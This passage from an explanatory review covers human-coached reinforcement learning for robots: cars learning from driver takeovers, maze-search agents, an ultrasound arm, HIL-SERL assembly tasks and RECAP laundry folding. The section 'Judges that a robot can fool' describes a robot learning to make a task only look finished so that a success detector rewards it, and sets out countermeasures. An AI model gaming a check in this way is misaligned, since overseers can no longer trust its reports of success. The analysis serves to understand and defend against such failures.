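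The same correction may not be enough there, because a gentle turn that works a second before the kerb can be too weak half a second later. A small *L* covers too few dangerous states, while a large *L* fills the training data with corrections that the person would no longer make. Cai and colleagues prove that the gap between the car and the person depends on both problems. They tested the method with people and simulated experts, but only in simulators. Another successor, *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), also reports better safety and less work for the operator in MetaDrive and CARLA tests, some with simulated disturbances such as cyberattacks.

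*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead works backwards from 11,162 takeovers in production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, where drivers or safety testers intervened in ordinary traffic. Each vehicle automatically saved the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after a takeover. Nobody had to spend extra time labelling the recordings. About 36 per cent of the raw recordings involved navigation, 34 per cent lane changes and 22 per cent obstacles.

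These drivers were not trying to teach, and they sometimes intervened too late or when the car's plan was reasonable. A car that imitates the recordings may therefore learn to drift towards an obstacle and correct at the last moment. Ren and colleagues created alternative paths by moving each human correction earlier by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, or up to about 35 metres at 50 kilometres per hour. They also added the car's own plans and random variations of them, in case the takeover had been unnecessary or the earlier correction would have taken the car off the road.

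A separate network learned from normal driving and from the takeovers how to score possible paths. In the six seconds before a takeover, the program replaced the recorded path with the best alternative if its score was clearly higher. It made this replacement in about a third of cases. The car then trained on the revised recordings.

The researchers tested each version of the car in 587 difficult scenes they had reconstructed from other recordings. The original car passed 416 of them (70.9 per cent), one that imitated the takeovers passed 442 (75.3 per cent) and one trained on the revised recordings passed 479 (81.6 per cent). Plain imitation made the car slightly worse at two of the five kinds of scene, including those where other vehicles cut in, which supports the argument that unedited takeovers can teach bad habits. Moving the corrections earlier without also randomly varying the car's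 plans gave an overall pass rate of only 73 per cent.

The car learned from real drivers, but the improved version was tested in recorded scenes rather than on the road. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths and could not respond if the car braked or swerved. The test covered only collisions and valid output, so a car could pass while driving inconsiderately. Even the best version passed only half of the scenes in which it had to steer around an obstacle with traffic approaching.

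### Why a search is hard to score

Everybody can see when a car hits a kerb, but if a search robot fails to detect a trapped person, nobody may know for hours. The most natural score for a search is the share of victims found, but rescuers do not know how many victims there are. A designer could count them in a simulated building and also reward the robot for covering ground, saving time and avoiding damage, but would then have to decide how much weight to give each goal.

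Suppose a robot can sweep a building in 10 minutes and detect 60 per cent of the victims, or sweep it in 30 minutes and detect 95 per cent. If rescuers have only 10 minutes, the fast sweep finds 60 per cent on average, while the slow one covers a third of the building and finds about 32 per cent. If they have 30 minutes, the robot can make three fast sweeps. Together these find 94 per cent, nearly as many as one slow sweep, provided each sweep has an independent chance of detecting each victim. If the missed victims are under rubble where a fast sweep cannot detect them, three fast sweeps still find only 60 per cent.

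The right speed for a search robot depends on how long the victims can survive and why the robot misses them. Risk also matters, because a robot that takes an unstable staircase may reach another floor or block the stairs for everyone else. An experienced rescuer can weigh these things on the spot better than a designer can beforehand, so search is well suited to coaching.

### Fifty coaches in a maze

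*GUIDE*, in which a coach gives continuous ratings, provides the best evidence so far on coached search, although its search tasks are games. According to the paper, most earlier studies of real-time coaching had fewer than ten trainers, often including the designers. GUIDE had 50 trainers, none with previous experience of the tasks or the algorithms.

In one game, an agent had to find a treasure in a maze that it could see only as it explored. It received 10 points for the treasure and lost 1 for every step, and each attempt lasted at most 15 seconds. In another game, it had to catch an opponent that ran away when the agent came near. The coach rated the agent by moving a mouse over a window, without clicking. In both games, the program added each rating to the game's reward and assumed a fixed delay of one second, based on the researchers' own trials.

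Each coach gave feedback for ten minutes per game, enough for about 40 full-length attempts. Meanwhile, a neural network learned to predict the ratings. The program held back one attempt in five from this training to check that the network was not just memorising. The network then rated the agent in the coach's place for another ten minutes.

The researchers tested the agents in mazes not used in training. Agents coached by the 15 people who scored best on cognitive tests had a success rate up to 30 per cent higher than the same algorithm without a coach, and up to 50 per cent higher than a version of Deep TAMER with the same amount of feedback. They also reached the uncoached algorithm's level in half the time. Averaged over all 50 coaches, GUIDE still did much better than the uncoached algorithm and beat Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. In a simpler bowling game, the methods performed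 about equally well.

Part of the benefit came from better exploration. After two minutes of coaching, the treasure hunters uncovered the maze faster than uncoached ones. By the end of training, both groups explored at about the same rate, so on this measure coaching mainly saved time.

The link between a coach's abilities and the agent's success is harder to judge. The paper reports a correlation of 7.522 between test ranking and performance, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. The *p*-value of 0.001 suggests some relationship exists, but its strength is unknown.

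Unlike most coaching studies, GUIDE also compared its coached agents with agents trained on a detailed reward function written by experts. This function rewarded the agent for exploring while the target was out of sight and for getting closer once it was visible. The researchers treated its results as an upper limit, and the best coaches' agents came close to it. The comparison shows how well untrained people can coach, but also that these games did not need a coach. An engineer could write a good reward because the program had access to the treasure's position and nothing in the maze could collapse. The instructions in *CREW*, the platform on which GUIDE runs, ask people to guide the agent to the treasure "as quickly as possible". The coaches did not have to weigh speed against safety or decide when an area had been searched well enough.

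Like TAMER, the network that replaces the coach is built on the assumption that a rating depends only on the state and the action. If coaches praise improvement, as the virtual dog experiment suggests, the network will keep praising an agent for beginner-level actions after the agent has improved. It also cannot respond to something the coach never saw. The researchers tested its predictions on new attempts at the same games and judged the results by eye, so it is unclear how it would rate a robot in an unfamiliar building.

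### Drones without coaches

All published evidence on coaching robots for search and rescue appears to come from simulation. Several recent projects combine drones, learning and people, but they do not use coaching.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning based Autonomous Decision-Making for Cooperative UAVs* (2025) includes experiments with real drones, which learned to fly indoors without satellite navigation. The frequent feedback they needed came from an artificial potential field, a formula in which the goal attracts the drone and obstacles repel it, similar to the shaping that Ng and colleagues studied. A drone can learn from this feedback to get through a doorway safely, but a person still has to decide which doorway is worth entering.

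*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes software that advises the human operator. Operators had 20 minutes to find as many targets as possible with a team of simulated drones in a town with buildings, parks and playgrounds. The researchers trained a model to estimate reward using data from one group of searches, then used it to advise operators in the other half of the town. Such advice may be useful where one person cannot watch every drone, but the drones do not learn from the operator's approval.

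*A ROS2 based Human-In-The-Loop Framework for UAV Search and Rescue Operations* (2026) is about drones that detect people and recognise their poses. One test used simulated worlds built for the paper with human models, and the other used a public dataset of real people's recorded gestures. Neither test involved a coach training a drone during a search.

### What the coach can see

A supervisor in a car sees roughly the same road as the car's cameras and finds out within seconds whether a manoeuvre was safe. But a driver cannot judge some things well, such as whether the car's approach to a crossing feels safe to pedestrians. The pedestrians in Fox and Ludvig's study were best placed to judge this, though pedestrians cannot normally press a button to give feedback. A search coach often sees only what the robot sends back. If the robot turns away from a dark room, the coach may have no more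 information than the robot about whether somebody is inside.

A person has less time to correct a car than a slow ground robot. During a one-second feedback delay, which GUIDE used, a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 14 metres, while a ground robot at half a metre per second travels 50 centimetres. A slow robot can also stop and wait for an answer. Rating its actions afterwards may therefore be enough to teach it where to search, whereas a car learning in traffic needs somebody who can take the controls. A fast drone close to a wall has the same problem as the car.

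The consequences of a mistake during learning also depend on where it happens. The 77 crashes in Peng's simulation harmed nobody, but even one could be fatal on a public road. A rescue robot can practise in an empty test building, where a fall wastes time and money. In a real rescue, a fall may also disable the only robot available or bring down rubble on the people it was sent to find.

Methods that learn from takeovers have a weakness in search because they treat the absence of a takeover as a sign that the person is satisfied. This assumption is often reasonable in driving, because an attentive supervisor will usually notice a dangerous manoeuvre. But in search, a coach who cannot see a victim in a dark room will let the robot drive past, and the robot will learn that it did nothing wrong.

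## Robot arms coached with ratings and corrections

The best evidence so far that coaching works on physical robots comes from robot arms. Like a slow ground robot, an arm can stop and wait while a person corrects it. It also works in one place, where the coach can see what it is doing.

### Guiding an ultrasound probe

To get a clear ultrasound image, a sonographer has to put the probe in the right place, tilt it correctly and press with the right force. Trainees practise under an expert who interrupts to correct them. In *Coaching a Robotic Sonographer*, Raina, Balakuntala and colleagues (2024) copied this arrangement with a seven-jointed robot arm that scanned phantoms (artificial models) of a urinary bladder.

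The robot mostly practised alone. A neural network from the group's earlier work rated each image from 1 to 5, or 0 if the probe was not pressing hard enough. The reward was

*r* = 10*b* + *q*/5,

where *q* is the rating and *b* is 1 for a top-rated image and 0 otherwise. At fixed intervals an expert stepped in. The robot paused, the expert pressed a button on its wrist that let the arm move freely, and then pushed the probe until the network rated the image 4 or higher. Because the robot waited, the algorithm did not have to guess which moment the coach meant.

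Raina and colleagues treat the coach's goal as something the robot cannot see, which makes coaching a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. If the robot chooses action *a*ʳ and the coach adds a correction *a*ᶜ, they assume that the probability of this correction is proportional to

e^*Q*(*s*, *a*ʳ + *a*ᶜ),

where *Q* is the value of the combined action, given the coach's goal. Each correction is then evidence about the goal. If the corrected action is worth 2 points more under one goal than under another, and the goals are otherwise alike, the correction multiplies the odds of the better-fitting goal by e², or about 7.4.

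To solve this problem exactly, the robot would have to track the probability of every possible goal, which is usually intractable when positions and forces vary continuously. The working program uses an approximation. It starts by bending the robot's planned path Πʳ towards the correction:

Πᶜ = Πʳ + μΠᵒ.

Πᵒ is a smooth offset that avoids sudden changes in acceleration, and μ sets its size. The program then adds two terms to the reward, a small bonus for states along the corrected path and a penalty for abrupt changes in position or force. It chooses the weights so that the corrected path scores higher than the old one. Finally, it fits a second policy to the corrected movements and penalises the robot's own policy for differing from it. One push therefore changes both the robot's movements and its reward. The program never calculates the probability of a goal, so the POMDP is more a justification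 for these steps than a part of the algorithm.

### What the reported gains compare

Raina and colleagues trained one policy without coaching and three with coaching at different intervals, each for up to 200,000 steps (about eight hours). They then ran ten trials of 50 steps on each phantom and counted the images rated 4 or 5. The second phantom had an extra layer of gel.

| Coaching | Steps until learning levelled off | Good images per trial, first phantom | Good images per trial, second phantom | Position error, first phantom |
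|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reached by 200,000 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 3.2 cm |
| Every 20,000 steps | About 150,000 | 8.2 | 5.9 | 2.3 cm |
| Every 10,000 steps | About 120,000 | 15.3 | 12.3 | 1.1 cm |
| Every 5,000 steps | 100,000 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 0.5 cm |

According to the abstract, coaching increased the learning rate by 25 per cent and the number of high-quality images by 74.5 per cent. Both figures describe the robot with the least coaching, and both understate the difference. The 25 per cent compares 150,000 steps with 200,000, but the uncoached robot was still learning when the researchers stopped it, so the saving was at least 25 per cent and may have been much larger. The 74.5 per cent comes from dividing the gain by the coached result instead of the uncoached one. On the first phantom, (8.2 − 2.1)/8.2 is 74.4 per cent, while the usual calculation, (8.2 − 2.1)/2.1, gives an increase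 of 290 per cent. Coaching every 5,000 steps, or about 20 sessions, produced roughly ten times as many good images as no coaching.

However, the uncoached robot was a weak baseline. It learned from the image rating alone, without the penalty for abrupt movements that the coached robots had. The image reward may also have encouraged it to linger. A practice attempt ended when the robot obtained a high-quality image, or after 50 steps. Going straight to a top-rated image earned 11 points, but staying where the image was rated 3 earned 0.6 points per step, or 30 points over a full attempt. Raina and colleagues report that the uncoached robot tended to stay in regions with poor images. They attribute this to the narrow range of suitable positions and forces, but they did not test whether the reward contributed.

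Each coaching session also ended with the probe in a good position, which showed the robot where to find the bladder. The experiment does not show whether 20 such examples would have helped as much if the robot had received them all before practising. The same network also supplied the reward, signalled when the expert should stop and counted the good images in the tests. Raina and colleagues measured the position errors against known correct positions, so these errors are a useful check on the network. Patients would be a harder test than phantoms, since they breathe and differ from each other.

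### Comparisons from people elsewhere

The ultrasound expert had to stand next to the robot. Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, had already tried a system in which people helped over the internet and the robot did not wait for their answers. Their system, GEAR, showed people two situations that the robot had been in and asked which was closer to the goal. It used the answers to estimate a distance *d* for each situation, assuming that people choose situation *i* over situation *j* with probability

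e^(−*d*ᵢ) / (e^(−*d*ᵢ) + e^(−*d*ⱼ)).

With distances of 1 and 2, for example, people would pick the nearer situation 73 per cent of the time.

The robot chose its next sub-goal from places it had already visited, favouring those with a small estimated distance. It ruled out places it had seldom reached from its current position, because an earlier method without this check had often sent robots towards sub-goals they could not reach. After each attempt, it treated the path it had taken as a correct example of how to reach the place where it ended up. The human answers therefore influenced only where the robot explored, so a wrong answer could waste time but did not become a reward. The robot also practised returning to the start so nobody had to carry it back.

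Balsells and colleagues tested GEAR on a wheeled TurtleBot that had to cross a furnished room and on an arm that had to push an object across a table. The TurtleBot used 453 answers from 40 people over eight hours, and the arm used 200 answers from 22 people in one hour. At about ten seconds per question, the 453 answers would have taken people about 75 minutes. Both robots also started with about ten demonstrations and learned their tasks.

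The GEAR paper reports no run of either robot without feedback, so it is unknown how much the answers contributed to the success. GEAR did better than several other methods in simulation, but a program supplied the answers in that comparison. In a separate simulated test with real people, answers from non-experts worked as well as those from experts. This could lower the cost of feedback, since almost anybody can say which of two pictures is closer to a goal.

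### One to six hours of supervised practice

GEAR's robots got their positions from an overhead camera and chose from at most nine movements. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) taught arms to work directly from camera images on tasks such as fitting a memory card into a computer. Their system, HIL-SERL, needs neither a shaped reward nor a coach who rates every movement.

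A coach first steers the arm to collect about 200 images of the finished task and 1,000 images of the unfinished task, which takes around five minutes. A neural network called the success detector learns to tell the two sets apart. The coach then gives 20 to 30 complete demonstrations. During practice, the robot receives a reward of 1 when the detector detects success and 0 otherwise, plus a small penalty for unnecessary gripper movements. The coach watches and can take over at any time with a SpaceMouse, a device that moves the arm in three dimensions.

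The robot learns *Q* values from all these experiences. The program keeps human actions in one store and the robot's practice in another, and puts corrections in both. It draws half of each training batch from each store, much as Peng and colleagues balanced their driving data. Unlike their car, the arm also receives a reward for finishing the task, so it can learn to replace a person's clumsy movement with a better one.

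Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, the imitation method used in the driving experiments. HG-DAgger ignores the reward. Both methods had the same number of attempts and a similar number of corrections. In the last two tasks below, people could not easily correct the robot while it was moving, so the comparison robot only imitated demonstrations.

| Task | Training with HIL-SERL | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
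|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Pick up and insert a USB connector | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Push a cable into a clip | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |
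| Flip an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% |

Each percentage comes from 100 trials. A robot that succeeds 100 times in a row could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent, which would matter in a factory, but few earlier coaching experiments come close to this level of reliability. The trained arms were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 seconds for imitation, because their training discounted later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a success after 50 steps is worth 0.61 and a success after 100 steps only 0.37, so the training favours speed in a way that imitating people does not.

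The coach had to be present during training, although corrections became shorter and rarer until the robot needed none. Luo and colleagues advise coaches to make specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because the algorithm then overestimates the value of earlier states. Peng's simulated car had a similar problem when it earned a reward for being overridden.

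These tasks were narrower than they may sound. Luo and colleagues trained a separate policy for each one, often started with the part already in the robot's gripper, and did not test the robot in unfamiliar surroundings. They disturbed some trained robots by moving the computer board or forcing a gripper open. The robots recovered in the examples they describe, but they give no success rates for those tests.

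### Removing the corrections or the reward

HIL-SERL combines a success signal, demonstrations and corrections. For three of the tasks, Luo and colleagues also tested versions with some of these missing.

| What the robot learned from | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success signal only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Success signal and 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitation of people, no success signal | 29% | 41% | 46% |
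| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The robot learned nothing from the success signal alone, as in the chain of 20 states. On the dashboard task, even 200 demonstrations did not solve this, though the full system started with only 20 to 30. A demonstration shows how to do the task from positions that a competent person passes through. A beginner robot soon leaves those positions, and a correction shows it how to get back.

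With corrections but no success signal, the robot learned to fit the panel 41 per cent of the time. With both, it succeeded every time, so neither could replace the other on this task. Corrections were impractical for the flipping task, but demonstrations and the success signal were enough. Giving the robot more demonstrations to imitate did not improve its flipping, as it succeeded 47 per cent of the time with 20 demonstrations and 46 per cent with 200.

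The results suggest that human actions bring the robot close enough to success for the reward to take effect, and that practice with the reward then makes the robot reliable. The results cover only three tasks, so it is hard to predict how much correction a new task will need.

### A general model that practises

HIL-SERL starts each task almost from scratch, apart from a pretrained image-processing network. The company Physical Intelligence starts with a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model's training data include tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, the company's method for improving this model through practice.

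The robot attempts a task, and people rate several aspects of the attempt's quality, which the researchers combine into a single label of success or failure. In some attempts, an expert also takes over by remote control to correct a mistake. The reward is −1 for every step, 0 at a successful end and a large negative number at a failed one. A second network, the value function, learns to use the camera images and the instruction to predict the total remaining reward. For successful attempts, this is minus the number of steps left.

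The program then compares each action with what the value function expected:

*A* = (reward over the next *N* steps) + *V*(after *N* steps) − *V*(now).

Suppose *N* = 50 and the value function estimates that a robot folding a shirt needs another 400 steps. If the estimate is 330 after 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, because the robot did 70 steps' worth of work in 50. If the robot instead drops the shirt and the estimate rises to 450, the advantage is −100. In COACH, a person supplied this advantage, whereas here a network calculates it from labels on whole attempts.

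RECAP reduces each advantage to one of two written labels, positive or negative, and trains the robot to reproduce all the recorded actions together with their labels. Bad actions stay in the data, but the robot learns them as examples of "negative". When it works on its own, the program gives it the "positive" label, and it produces the kind of action that went with that label in training. Suppose that the robot grips a shirt by the collar in 20 per cent of all recorded cases, but in 60 per cent of those marked positive. With the positive label it will grip the collar 60 per cent of the time. The program can exaggerate the difference, with an exponent β:

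new probability ∝ old probability × (probability when positive / old probability)^β.

With β = 2, the robot would grip the collar 90 per cent of the time. Amin and colleagues found that high values of β could make movements too aggressive, so they mostly adjusted the threshold for "positive" instead. During practice on a task, they generally set it so that about 40 per cent of the robot's new data counted as positive, which meant the standard rose as the robot improved. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, they lowered this share to 10 per cent.

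Human corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value function predicts. This protects useful corrections that look like a step backwards, such as unfolding a badly folded sleeve. It also means the robot learns poor corrections as if they were good.

### Folding, coffee and boxes

The company tested the method on folding laundry, making espresso on a commercial machine and assembling cardboard boxes in a factory. An attempt could take from just over three to ten minutes, depending on the task. Amin and colleagues compared the results with those of the same model after it had trained on demonstrations of each task but before it had practiced.

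Practice more than doubled successful attempts per hour for espresso and for the harder laundry task, which was measured on button-up shirts. It also roughly halved failures. The final success rate exceeded 90 per cent on every task except the harder laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours in one run, and in another it folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. The company ran these tests itself, but the tasks are much closer to ordinary work than the grids and coloured balls of earlier coaching studies.

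Amin and colleagues tested what practice could achieve without corrections by training the robot to fold T-shirts and shorts using only its own attempts and the outcome labels. They collected 300 attempts on four robots in each of two rounds. The success rate passed 90 per cent after the first round, and after the second the robot completed 50 per cent more items per hour than before practice. In another test, the robot at first often failed to fold one T-shirt with the collar facing up, but after two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

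Box assembly used both kinds of feedback, with 600 unassisted attempts and 360 corrected ones in each round. Its output fell after the first round, then doubled after the second. The results show what outcome labels can do alone, but Amin and colleagues do not report the same task with and without corrections, so it is unclear how much the corrections added. They say corrections mainly helped the robot recover from large mistakes and find new solutions. They consider corrections less useful for speed and other subtle qualities, because taking control of the robot disrupts the task and even experts are inconsistent.

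In HIL-SERL, by contrast, the dashboard robot failed every time without corrections. This is probably because it had no successes for labels to reinforce, whereas the laundry robot could already fold clothes before practice began. A coach deciding whether to correct a robot or just label its attempts could therefore first check whether the robot ever succeeds alone.

This also helps explain why one label per attempt was enough, when an earlier example needed about 6,400 verdicts to evaluate a single action. Here the robot was already competent instead of acting at random, and each success also had a recorded completion time. The value function could reuse what it had learned from similar images in other attempts and tasks. The way RECAP uses the labels also mattered. On the same T-shirt recordings, two more conventional algorithms, AWR and PPO, hardly improved on the model's pre-practice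 performance.

### Getting more from each correction

*ReF-HIL* (2026) builds on HIL-SERL. A correction shows one good movement, but the algorithm must also estimate the values of the countless slightly different movements an arm can make. *ReF-HIL* shapes these estimates around the actions that people took. The paper tests this method on five physical tasks, including precise assembly and handling soft objects, and compares it with other methods, including HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger. Each task starts with 20 successful demonstrations, and the researchers measure how often the robot succeeds and how much intervention it needs.

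*Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes several other approaches. One decides when to bring in a human by estimating how uncertain the robot's policy is. Another, HAPO, uses interventions to steer vision-language-action models away from unsatisfactory movements. *Semantics-to-Contact* criticises this work for applying reinforcement learning to a whole task at once instead of separating its stages, and for paying too little attention to changes in what the cameras see. Luo and colleagues had manually divided the assembly of an IKEA shelf into stages. They trained three policies and joined them with scripted movements. The robot completed the shelf in all ten trials, compared with one in ten for imitation.

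### Judges that a robot can fool

A success detector makes a coach's job much easier because the coach no longer has to report every success, but the robot can exploit the detector's errors. HIL-SERL's detectors were generally more than 95 per cent accurate on test images. If the test images, like the training images, had five failures for every success, a detector that always output "failure" would have been right 83 per cent of the time. The overall accuracy also does not show how many errors were false successes, which are more dangerous than false failures.

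Even rare false successes add up when a detector checks many images. If it wrongly accepted 1 per cent of them at random, 63 per cent of failed attempts with 100 images would contain at least one false success. Systematic errors can be worse, because the robot can learn to repeat them. Suppose a robot can insert a memory card in 50 steps with a 90 per cent chance of success. With γ = 0.99, this is worth about 0.54. Suppose it can also reach a position in 20 steps where the card only looks inserted from the camera's angle, and the detector always accepts this. That false success is worth about 0.82, so the robot will learn to reach this position instead of inserting the card. As with the CASBOT recordings, test images from an arm steered by people are unlikely to include such a position.

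Luo and colleagues collected extra images when needed to correct the success detector's false successes and false failures. A coach who is watching can also notice when the robot is rewarded without having completed the task. In the computer tasks, the computer started up after the robot assembled it, which provided a check that did not depend on the detector.

The detector can also keep learning during practice. VICE, a method that Balsells and colleagues used as a comparison, trains its detector with examples of the goal as successes and the robot's own recent states as failures. If the robot finds a position that fools the detector, that position soon enters the training data as a failure. But once the robot begins to reach the goal, real successes enter as failures too. GEAR did better than VICE in simulation. Balsells and colleagues attribute this partly to the more accurate signal from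 comparisons, although the comparisons came from a program that knew the distance to the goal.

Vision-language models, which are trained on both images and text, could score attempts at many tasks without a new detector for each. Luo and colleagues mention earlier attempts to use such general models as a source of reward. The value function in π∗0.6 is itself a vision-language model that estimates progress. In Amin and colleagues' plots of several attempts, its estimates fell when the robot made a mistake and rose when it made progress. These plots are encouraging, but they cover too few attempts to show how often the model is wrong.

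RECAP limits the damage from such errors in two ways. The robot learns from actions that it or a person has taken, so it does not search freely for movements that the value function overrates. After each round, people label the new attempts, and the value function trains on them. If the value function had overrated a way of holding the shirt that led to failures, those labels would lower its estimate. Amin and colleagues list human labelling among the tasks that future systems might automate. If the same vision-language model then scored both progress and success, its mistakes could pass uncorrected from one round of practice to the next.
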